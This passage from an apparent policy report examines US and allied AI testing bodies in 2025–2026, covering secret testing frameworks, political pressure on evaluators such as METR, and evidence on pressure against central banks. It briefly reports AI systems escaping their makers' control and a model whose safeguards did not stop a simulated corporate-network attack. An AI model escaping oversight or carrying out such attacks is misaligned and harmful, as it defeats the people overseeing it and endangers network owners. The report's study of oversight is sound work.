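Three days after the resignation, the centre and the UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers acknowledged that the simulation had no active defenders, so the result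 is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected networks.

The White House said it had finished the new AI testing framework by the August deadline, but it would not describe the contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details either. Only participating companies would see the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the June order did not require the government to release it. The document was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month.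 Officials still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The second renaming also came that autumn. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still using the old term in December. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same job the center had in 2025, which is to be the industry's main contact in government for testing. The change in who supervises the staff matters more than the new name.

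In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information, gives the official reason as poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to the story, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre in April, before Executive Order 14409 was issued.

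By early November, two former officials had told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that politicians would soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and perhaps add to its small budget of $10 million a year. The centre still had no permanent head.

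The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists the Kimi K3 report, an August item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, guidance on preparing for incidents, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. Khanna complained more narrowly that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre still publishes some work, but officials outside it have shown that they can decide what it says.

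### Evidence against a general retreat

In the same months, the administration took AI danger more seriously than it had in 2025. The May agreements and the June order both came after Mythos Preview made public an advance in AI hacking ability. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Biden's order, by contrast, had mostly asked companies for information. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treated the June order, and a memorandum from the same week on military and intelligence uses, as the latest shift by an administration struggling to find a clear policy.

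In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump also asked companies to join a voluntary safety pact with "tremendous self-policing". He has not said how anyone will check that the companies keep to it. In December he was still promoting the term "super intelligence", but added, in the remarks Giella quotes, that "we have to be a little bit careful".

Talks with China moved in the same direction. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).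 Bessent added that humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such promise in any written statement released after the talks. Without an agreed text, the guardrails aren't yet a measure that could be kept or lost, but a government that dismissed all warnings about AI would be unlikely to have raised them.

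Officials wanted specialists to tell them what the models could do, which is hard to reconcile with a simple collapse of confidence in AI experts. But they gave the leading role to an intelligence agency, whose specialists are used to working in secret, and reduced the role of civilian scientists who normally publish. Since the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this arrangement and to the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners, and proposes independent assessors.

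### What fell together, and why

Of the ten measures, one ended, one has lost some of its substance, and one is behind schedule. A fourth, the International AI Safety Report, lost US backing. A fifth, the new US testing framework, exists, but outsiders can't examine it. The other five are in force or about to be, although Britain narrowed its institute's remit and New York softened its law before it took effect.

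The clearest common-cause failure came in January 2025, when a single repeal ended many duties and agency tasks at once. A smaller one followed between May and August 2026. The testing agreements disappeared from the website, the centre's reports stopped for a time in June, and the government kept its new benchmarks and new framework secret. Anyone relying on those four sources to check one another would have lost most of them within about three months. The repeal and the halt to the centre's reports were 17 months apart, so they were not a joint failure in the engineers' sense.

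The control channel explains the pattern best. The president or his appointees could change three of the ten measures without asking a legislature: the repealed order, the weakened centre and the secret framework. Changing the other seven required action by a foreign government, an international group of sponsors or a legislature, and none of those seven has closed or stopped publishing. For example, the threshold of 10^26 operations disappeared from federal policy with Biden's order but is still law in California. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just ten measures and they differ in other ways too.

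Distrust of experts might also produce this pattern, because the three measures under the president's control rely more heavily on experts than most of the others do. An Illinois law is partial evidence against that explanation. It requires developers to submit to outside auditors, which makes it about as dependent on experts as a statute can be, and the governor signed it the month after the federal centre's reports were halted. But Illinois has a Democratic government, so its choices are weak evidence of how Republican voters feel about AI evaluators.

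There is less evidence for **the trust channel**. If the public had lost faith in technical judgment, the rules that rely on it most should have suffered most. Federal policy instead came to rely on it more, moving from a computing threshold to a capability threshold that experts apply in secret. The British institute kept publishing through the American upheaval and wrote a report with its American counterpart during it. Where trust did matter, it seems to have been officials' trust. If Khanna's account of Burns's removal is right, a quarrel with one company led to a government scientist losing his job at a different institution. That would be a kind of spillover, but it involved a few people in Washington and didn't require a change in public opinion.

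**The resource channel** is hard to judge. The centre is small and has lost staff, but no measure in the table ended because its money ran out. It is more worrying that the American and British testers both rely on the same few American companies for access to the most important models they test. In August, Axios could not find out whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. A decision in Washington to limit early access to American testers could weaken the British institute even if no British politician or voter wanted that.

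The rival explanations fit different parts of the record:

- **A change of president** accounts for the repeal of January 2025 and probably for the first renaming. It can't account for the events of 2026, when the same man was in office throughout and his policy on testing moved in two directions at once.
- **Competition with China** appears in almost every official justification, and it fits the centre's continued reports on Chinese models. But Budd used the same competition to argue for publishing more, and the reported silence on Chinese propaganda runs against the administration's own AI Action Plan of 2025, which told the centre to study it and to publish "as appropriate".
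- **Industry lobbying** clearly helped to delay the EU's rules, and companies backed the campaign for pre-emption. It explains the centre's troubles badly, since OpenAI had asked for the centre to be strengthened just before the halt.
- **Secrecy for security** is the best explanation for the classified benchmarks, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help hackers and let developers train their models to pass it. It explains less well why the centre could publish on Kimi K3's hacking skills but reportedly not on its propaganda, or why the whole framework has to be secret, including terms that contain no technical details.

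The struggle for control inside the administration fills some of those gaps. Cairncross and Kratsios helped run the centre from April, Cairncross helped stop its reports in June, and both were to receive its senior staff in October. Officials who want to run a testing programme have a reason to control what it publishes, whether or not they trust the scientists. Such a struggle can also do lasting, unintended damage. If the centre can't publish useful results, the public has little reason to defend it when someone attacks its competence.

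The president's "hoax" posts about AI danger and the attacks on the evaluator METR came in September 2026, after the centre had lost its director and officials had halted its reports and kept the framework secret. Public hostility to AI experts therefore can't have caused those decisions, although it could make them harder to reverse.

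## The September 2026 campaign against AI evaluators and researchers

In September 2026, politicians, activists and commentators accused AI safety experts of being dishonest or bought. These accusations went further than the usual complaint that safety rules cost too much. They are the closest AI policy has come to a trust shock, a sudden event that lowers confidence in an expert body. If distrust spreads easily from one safety measure to another, some of the damage should have been visible by December.

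### From a resignation to the "hoax" posts

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained on X that he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that the post had 173 million views by September 25 and cites polling in which public attention to AI rose more in a week than it had in the previous year.

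Days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that asked AI companies to coordinate on slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with nearly the access of an employee, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. He named METR, which has only about 35 employees, as an example of an evaluator for this nearly official role.

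On September 13, President Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day he wrote on Truth Social that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Trump's post was a clear partisan cue, a signal from a leader that tells supporters which side to take. On September 19 he repeated the word "hoax" but also promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar to watch for the technology's bad side. According to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026), he thought the existing courts could deal with any harm.

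Others attacked the experts themselves. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, and critics often call its members "doomers" for expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. On September 14, Bass (2026) demanded a congressional investigation of what he called the "Anthropic Network", starting with METR. Two days later, Eagleman (2026) wrote on X that METR was a "far-left" outfit evaluating its own circle's work.

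### Who was posting

Johnston, who works in AI advocacy, wanted to know whether this was honest scepticism or an organised campaign. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR or argued that liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned.

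Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. The network included Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups linked to the industry, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this advocacy. Alliance For The Future, an anti-regulation group that doesn't disclose its donors, and the *All-In* podcast were also prominent.

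These results don't show that the industry produced the backlash. Johnston picked the accounts because they were spreading the criticism, so he can't say what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties, or how many readers believed it. He acknowledges that posts about METR would have jumped without any coordination, since Amodei had just put METR in the news. Some of the most active posters had no known ties to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who thinks safety fears are industry hype.

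Johnston does show that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation were loudly accusing others of having been paid. That is a reason to doubt the accusers' motives, but the accusation could still be true.

### The money behind the evaluators

The critics' strongest argument is that even an honest evaluator whose donors, friends and future employers all do well when a developer does well may go easy on that developer without noticing.

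Bass began with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic and placed the stock in his foundation, Good Ventures. Bass estimated that the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, when it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He also described Good Ventures as the overwhelming funder of the groups that study and publicise AI danger. He argued that if Anthropic collapsed, many of METR's backers would too, so METR could not risk doing the company real harm.

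Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces METR's funding more carefully. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor to nonprofit work on AI, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. It supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and that programme later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof.

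METR's own statements contradict Bass's claim that it is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its first large grant, about $17 million in 2024, came through a funding collective whose members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's list of donors doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose donors it doesn't identify.

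Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but if Gyges is right about the RAND grant, METR has indirectly received money from Anthropic's investors. Bass is the only source for the $7.7 billion figure, although his argument would be almost as strong if the stake were half that size.

METR does accept free tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars and that an evaluator that takes them can't call itself independent. METR's head, Beth Barnes, once conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and listed free access to models as one of them. At the time, Barnes was also open to donations from developers' employees if they made up less than half of METR's funding. METR has since tightened that rule.

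Transluce, another evaluator, has closer financial ties to developers than METR does. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. A critic working from the published accounts would have attacked Transluce first. Critics probably targeted METR because Amodei had named it.

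### Shared staff and shared beliefs

The personal ties are easier to document than the money. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead investigator of a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face was married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

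AI companies reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have built frontier models are the best at testing them. This is probably true, and it explains why the ties exist. But auditing rules restrict an accountant's ties to a client even when those ties help the accountant understand the client's business.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a standard for independence called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the same people appeared across the Forum's members. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member, had been an ethics adviser at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei hired him in 2017, and later worked for a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

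Bak-Coleman examines the standard itself in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they won't be invited back after a harsh report. The first two gaps look fixable, but the third exists wherever a developer decides who gets access, and only a legal right of access would close it.

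Some critics object to what the experts believe, regardless of who pays them. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti argued that AI developers and the people who warn about them share an almost religious belief that superintelligence is coming. In his view, this belief leads them to favour rules that would leave the technology with a few companies. If Petti is right, even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest could have the same blind spots as the developer.

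Michael Lind's comparison with the pandemic is also about judgment more than money. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) argues that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can handle AI. Lind sees AI as a set of tools with particular uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, not as a single technology to regulate. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both pointed to existing law. Khan relied on existing law less than he suggests, since she wanted to "pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

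The Covid comparison could spread distrust to more experts than the funding claims can. Many people believe that governments closed schools and businesses on the advice of experts who were sincere but overconfident, or who ignored the harm the closures would do. Someone who sees AI warnings the same way has a reason to discount every AI safety expert, including those who have no donors.

### The replies

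In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputes the claim that companies invented the danger of AI to sell their products or shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Amodei was debating the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander adds that former employees have spoken out against their own financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024.

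The survey is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and that many people outside the companies share it. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is a good example of such an outsider. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Alexander also cites, is a weaker example because he worked at Google until 2023. The survey also weakens Petti's argument, since a belief this common among academics can't be confined to one movement.

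Alexander rebuts the claim that the warnings are a corporate plot, but this does little to defend METR. Unaffiliated researchers could be right about the danger even if METR is too close to Anthropic to report on it fairly, so Gyges could accept Alexander's whole argument and still reject METR as an auditor.

The attackers also contradict one another about what regulation would do. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Bass thought it would make Anthropic richer and more powerful. The contradiction hardly weakens the campaign, because either account gives people a reason to ignore the experts.

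### How one accusation reached many bodies

A critic who calls safety tests faulty has to make a separate case against each one, but an accusation against a donor applies to everyone who takes the donor's money, and nobody needs to read their work first. The accusation in Bass's post applied to both METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

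Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extended the argument furthest. It described developers, evaluators, donors, journalists and researchers as one self-reinforcing system, and compared them to the disinformation specialists it accuses of censoring social media. Readers who already distrusted those specialists could extend that distrust to AI testers they had never heard of.

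Shared donors and staff can make safety measures fail together, usually because the measures depend on the same resources. In September the funding continued, but the shared donors gave critics a reason to distrust all the recipients at once. A common funder can therefore also expose safety measures to a shared loss of trust.

METR also has official ties that a future campaign could use. METR lists most of them on its own website:

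| Safety measure or public body | METR's connection |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute is both a partner and a donor |
| EU AI Act | METR has a paid contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control |
| Company safety frameworks | METR prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities |
| US testing centre | METR belongs to a consortium set up under the centre's original name |
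| California's Cybersecurity Task Force | METR is a member |
| Anthropic's risk reports | METR reviews them |

If METR lost its reputation, critics could ask why the British institute funded it and why the European AI Office pays for its advice. Distrust is more likely to spread abroad this way than through a general loss of faith in science, but there would still have to be British or European politicians who wanted to use it.

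### What happened to the evaluators afterwards

In the months after the attacks, a METR team began work at Anthropic with employee-like access, which the company announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require some redactions, and it supplies the team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

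These terms are better than the old ones. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they had worked on under the old terms. Those terms let Anthropic block the review entirely, although the company did not do so or redact anything.

In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), says that the assessors will publish independently within an agreed scope, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The four include the evaluator that critics attacked most and another that received more than a third of its 2025 revenue from developers' employees.

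METR then criticised Anthropic, its host. On November 5 it published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that METR prompted the change.

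The finding of rapid progress is compatible with Bass's theory, since a report that Anthropic's AI is improving unusually fast might help the company sell shares. METR's public statement that Anthropic's own risk report was wrong fits the theory less well. But outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators with better access are likely to rely on more secret evidence, so the public has to trust them more.

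There is no sign that the shared funder, Coefficient Giving, reduced its support. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, the month after the campaign. Its largest grant to Epoch AI in 2025 was $8.5 million. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, so its grants are weak evidence about METR's income, but no evaluator is known to have lost a major donor over the attacks.

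Congress also kept listening to evaluators. On September 30, METR's president testified about dangerous incidents involving AI agents before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gives the full text. The administration had mocked effective altruists, but it was now sponsoring a pact that depended on outside experts. In that pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

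Three months is a short time, and the critics had no legal power over METR or its donors. The developers also had their own reasons to keep evaluators, including the Accord and Amodei's public promise. The campaign shows that an evaluator can survive hostile attention while its funders and the companies it tests still want it. No one knows how it would do if a developer wanted it gone. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and a developer that wanted to end access could now cite the critics.

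METR's standing in the executive branch is less secure. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

Commercial firms may gain most from these doubts. On September 18 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator, though the attacks were probably too recent to have prompted the choice. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is nearly 60 times METR's 2024 grant. Attacks on effective altruism don't apply well to a consulting firm, but Accenture has its own conflict of interest because it earns money by helping businesses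 use AI.

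## What statistical studies show about political pressure on central banks

AI evaluators have faced organised political attacks for only a few months, but central banks have faced them for decades. A central bank sets the interest rates that determine the cost of borrowing, and in most countries appointed specialists now run it without taking orders from the government. Few voters can check these specialists' decisions, which can make a politician lose an election. Central banks are therefore a fair test of what happens when politicians attack experts. Economists can also measure prices before and after each attack, whereas nobody can measure AI safety in this way.

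Central banks have much more money, power and legal protection than any AI testing body, so the same pressure would probably harm a testing body more.

### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

When interest rates fall, people borrow and spend more and firms hire, but prices rise later. A government facing an election is therefore tempted to cut rates, because the boom can come before the vote and the inflation after it. But people learn to expect this, so they demand higher wages and charge higher prices in advance, which causes inflation without the boom.

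Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, trace the case for independence to a model of this problem that the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983. In a simple version, the government tries to minimise

(a/2) × π² − b × (π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a is how much the government dislikes inflation, and b is how much it gains from an inflationary surprise.

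1. Once people have formed their expectations, the government's best choice is π = b/a.
2. People can work this out, so they expect inflation of b/a.
3. Nobody is surprised, so the government gains nothing, but inflation is b/a when it could have been zero.

If a is 1 and b is 4, inflation is 4%. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments hand the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than they do. A central banker with an a of 2 would choose 2%. This works only if people believe that politicians can't overrule the banker, so political pressure might do damage even when the banker ignores it.

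### Trump's tweets and interest-rate futures

In April 2018 President Trump began attacking the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on Twitter and demanding lower interest rates. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) used the tweets to test whether traders thought the Fed was independent. It looked at futures contracts whose value depends on the Fed's interest rate in a later month. If traders had thought the Fed was immune to pressure, the tweets should not have moved the prices of these contracts. The study compared the last trade before each tweet with the first trade at least five minutes after it, and left out tweets that coincided with other important economic news.

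The average tweet lowered the expected interest rate by 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Fed usually moves rates by 25 basis points at a time, so each tweet raised the chance of a cut by about one percentage point on average. The effect was larger for contracts that expired later and almost zero for those that expired before the Fed's next meeting. Randomly chosen tweets on other subjects had no systematic effect. Over a full day, the average effect grew to 2.15 basis points, but unrelated news also had more time to move prices.

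These numbers are small, but only five of the 50 most closely watched economic indicators moved expectations more. Traders evidently thought the president could influence the Fed. The evidence that he did influence it is weaker. In July 2019 the Fed cut rates for the first time in 11 years. Bianchi and colleagues estimate that the tweets left rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than they would have been. The estimate comes from a statistical model of the whole economy, has wide margins of error, and is based on only a short period of tweets.

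Trump's pressure may have reached the Fed through traders. One reason given for the July cut was that markets already expected it, and the Fed doesn't like to surprise them. If traders expected a cut because they thought the Fed would give in to Trump, their expectation made it harder for the Fed not to cut.

### Nixon's meetings with Arthur Burns

In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials in US presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. A meeting doesn't prove pressure, since a president might simply want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore built his study around one episode in which the motive was clear.

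Nixon blamed tight money for his defeat in the 1960 election and did not want to lose the same way in 1972. He spoke with the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, compared with an average of three times per quarter for all presidents. In his private diary, Burns described a stern letter in which Nixon predicted disaster unless the money supply grew. The Fed then eased policy by more than the state of the economy seemed to justify. Of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee between Burns's arrival and the 1972 election, 20 were for tighter policy.

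Drechsel put the meetings into a model that estimates how interest rates, prices, output and government finances affect one another over time. He defined a political pressure shock as an unexpected event that brings more meetings, lower interest rates and higher prices. He also assumed that such shocks were the main cause of the jump in meetings in late 1971. Ten extra meetings in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices about 4% higher after several years. At that rate, half of Nixon's pressure kept up for six months, or 17 meetings, would raise prices by about 7% (1.7 × 4%). Drechsel found no sign that output or employment rose.

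There are several reasons to treat the 7% as a rough figure:

- Drechsel assumed that prices rise in the first two quarters. The data only determined what happened after that.
- Many of his results hold with 68% probability, which is normal for this type of model but a low bar elsewhere.
- Without the Nixon episode, the effect on prices is close to zero after three quarters. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave similar results to the main estimate, so the finding doesn't rest on Nixon alone.
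- The effect is weaker when the data start in 1951, the year the Fed gained its formal independence.

An earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, estimated the rise at more than 8%. Either figure is a small part of that period's inflation, since US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981.

Professional forecasters did not begin to expect higher inflation until about three years after a pressure shock. By then a president may have been re-elected, as Nixon was in November 1972 with an approval rating of 62%.

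Publicity seems to have made the damage worse. When Drechsel limited the analysis to pressure that newspapers reported, the same cut in interest rates raised prices by about 8%, twice as much as in his main estimate. A cut made under pressure also affected expected inflation much more than an ordinary cut did. This is some of the best evidence that an expert body can become less effective because people doubt its independence, even if it keeps all its legal powers. However, Drechsel measured the doubts of professional economists, not the general public.

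### Pressure on 118 central banks

Finding out whether central banks come under attack together requires data from many countries. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) covers 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. Binder read the regular country reports that two research firms write for businesses and noted each quarter whether a government was pressing its central bank, and whether the bank was resisting or giving in. About 10% of the banks faced pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser policy.

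*De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder, 2024) extends the record to 2019, by which time 39% of the banks had faced reported pressure at least once. Reported pressure was becoming more common and peaked in the first quarter of 2019, when 14% of the banks faced it, compared with 6% in an average quarter. Populist leaders were about twice as likely as others to apply pressure, and a nationalist government was the strongest predictor. Pressure was rarer in countries with strong checks and balances.

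Legal independence made almost no difference to how often a bank came under pressure. Inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure even when the bank resisted, perhaps because people thought it might give in next time. If that explanation is right, an attack on AI testers could make them somewhat less useful even if their reports stayed the same.

Binder's evidence shows that political pressure and inflation tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. A government in economic trouble may attack its central bank while prices are rising for other reasons. The country reports will have missed private pressure, and their writers may have looked harder for interference where inflation was high. The legal scores Binder used also appear to stop in 2012, so they would not reflect laws that governments weakened later in the decade.

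Replacing the governor is more drastic than criticism and easier to observe. Bolhuis and colleagues examined 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They used news reports to decide which changes were political, then compared the economy afterwards with economies elsewhere. After a political change, interest rates fell, inflation rose, and growth increased temporarily. Drechsel found no such gain in growth, so economists disagree about whether politicians benefit.

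Forecasters raised their long-term inflation expectations by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years when the new governor favoured unconventional policies, but did not change them when the new governor was conventional, even if the appointment was political. This result should be read with some caution because the classification of governors as conventional or unconventional drew on their whole terms in office, including what they did after the appointment.

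Political changes were also concentrated in a handful of countries, and most of the advanced economies in the study had none. The control channel would produce this pattern, since each government can dismiss only its own governor. If distrust of economists had spread easily across borders, the damage should have been more widespread, especially after the 2008 financial crisis hurt the reputation of central banks almost everywhere.

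A count cited by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, found 35 reforms after 2016 that increased central banks' legal independence and seven that reduced it. But Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, found that appointments of governors became more political after reforms meant to keep politicians out. Politicians who can no longer give a governor orders have more reason to pick one who will do what they want without being told. A count of laws would miss this form of hollowing out.

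### What the public thinks of the Fed

Americans who lean towards one party tend to suspect the Fed of favouring the other. Kuang, Weber and Xie (2024) surveyed 5,205 people for *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve*. According to CFO Dive, a business news site, 66% of those who leaned Democratic thought the Fed favoured Republicans, while 60% of those who leaned Republican thought it favoured Democrats.

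Trust in the Fed also varies by party. Binder, Couture and Smit report in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* that it was highest among supporters of the president's party in every year from 2001 to 2023. When they ran a new survey experiment before and after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the pattern no longer held. Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did, although their party held the presidency. Trump's years of attacks on the Fed could explain this, but the survey can't separate their effect from other causes.

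Despite their lower trust, Republicans expected much less inflation than Democrats did. When people explained their answers, tariffs and Trump himself stood out. Households therefore seem to react differently from the professional forecasters in Drechsel's study. An attack on the Fed's independence may affect most people's inflation expectations less than their opinion of the president does.

People don't necessarily want politicians to take over from experts they distrust. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) found in a survey experiment that support for an independent central bank rose when people learned that the president would gain influence if the bank lost its independence. Many Americans have distrusted the Fed for more than twenty years, but Congress has not taken away its control of interest rates, so distrust alone was evidently not enough to end its independence.

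### Turkey's dismissed governors

Turkey's central bank was one of the world's more independent by law. Binder gives it a legal independence score of 0.9, around the 90th percentile. But it was under political pressure in 60% of the quarters she studied, and it comes first in her list of the banks that gave in most often.

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who argued that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate to 19%. When markets reopened, the lira at one point lost more than a tenth of its value.

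Erdoğan kept pressing for lower rates. Ağbal's successor began cutting them in September 2021, when inflation was already close to 20%, and had brought the main rate down to 14% by December. In October 2022 official annual inflation passed 85%. Energy prices were rising everywhere that year because of the war in Ukraine, but inflation in the euro area peaked at about 11%, so energy can explain only part of Turkey's inflation.

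After voters re-elected Erdoğan in May 2023, he appointed more conventional economists, and Turkey's central bank raised its main rate from 8.5% to 50% in less than a year. A government can apparently restore a central bank's freedom to act quite fast if it wants to, but by then Turkish savers had already lost money under the earlier policy.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

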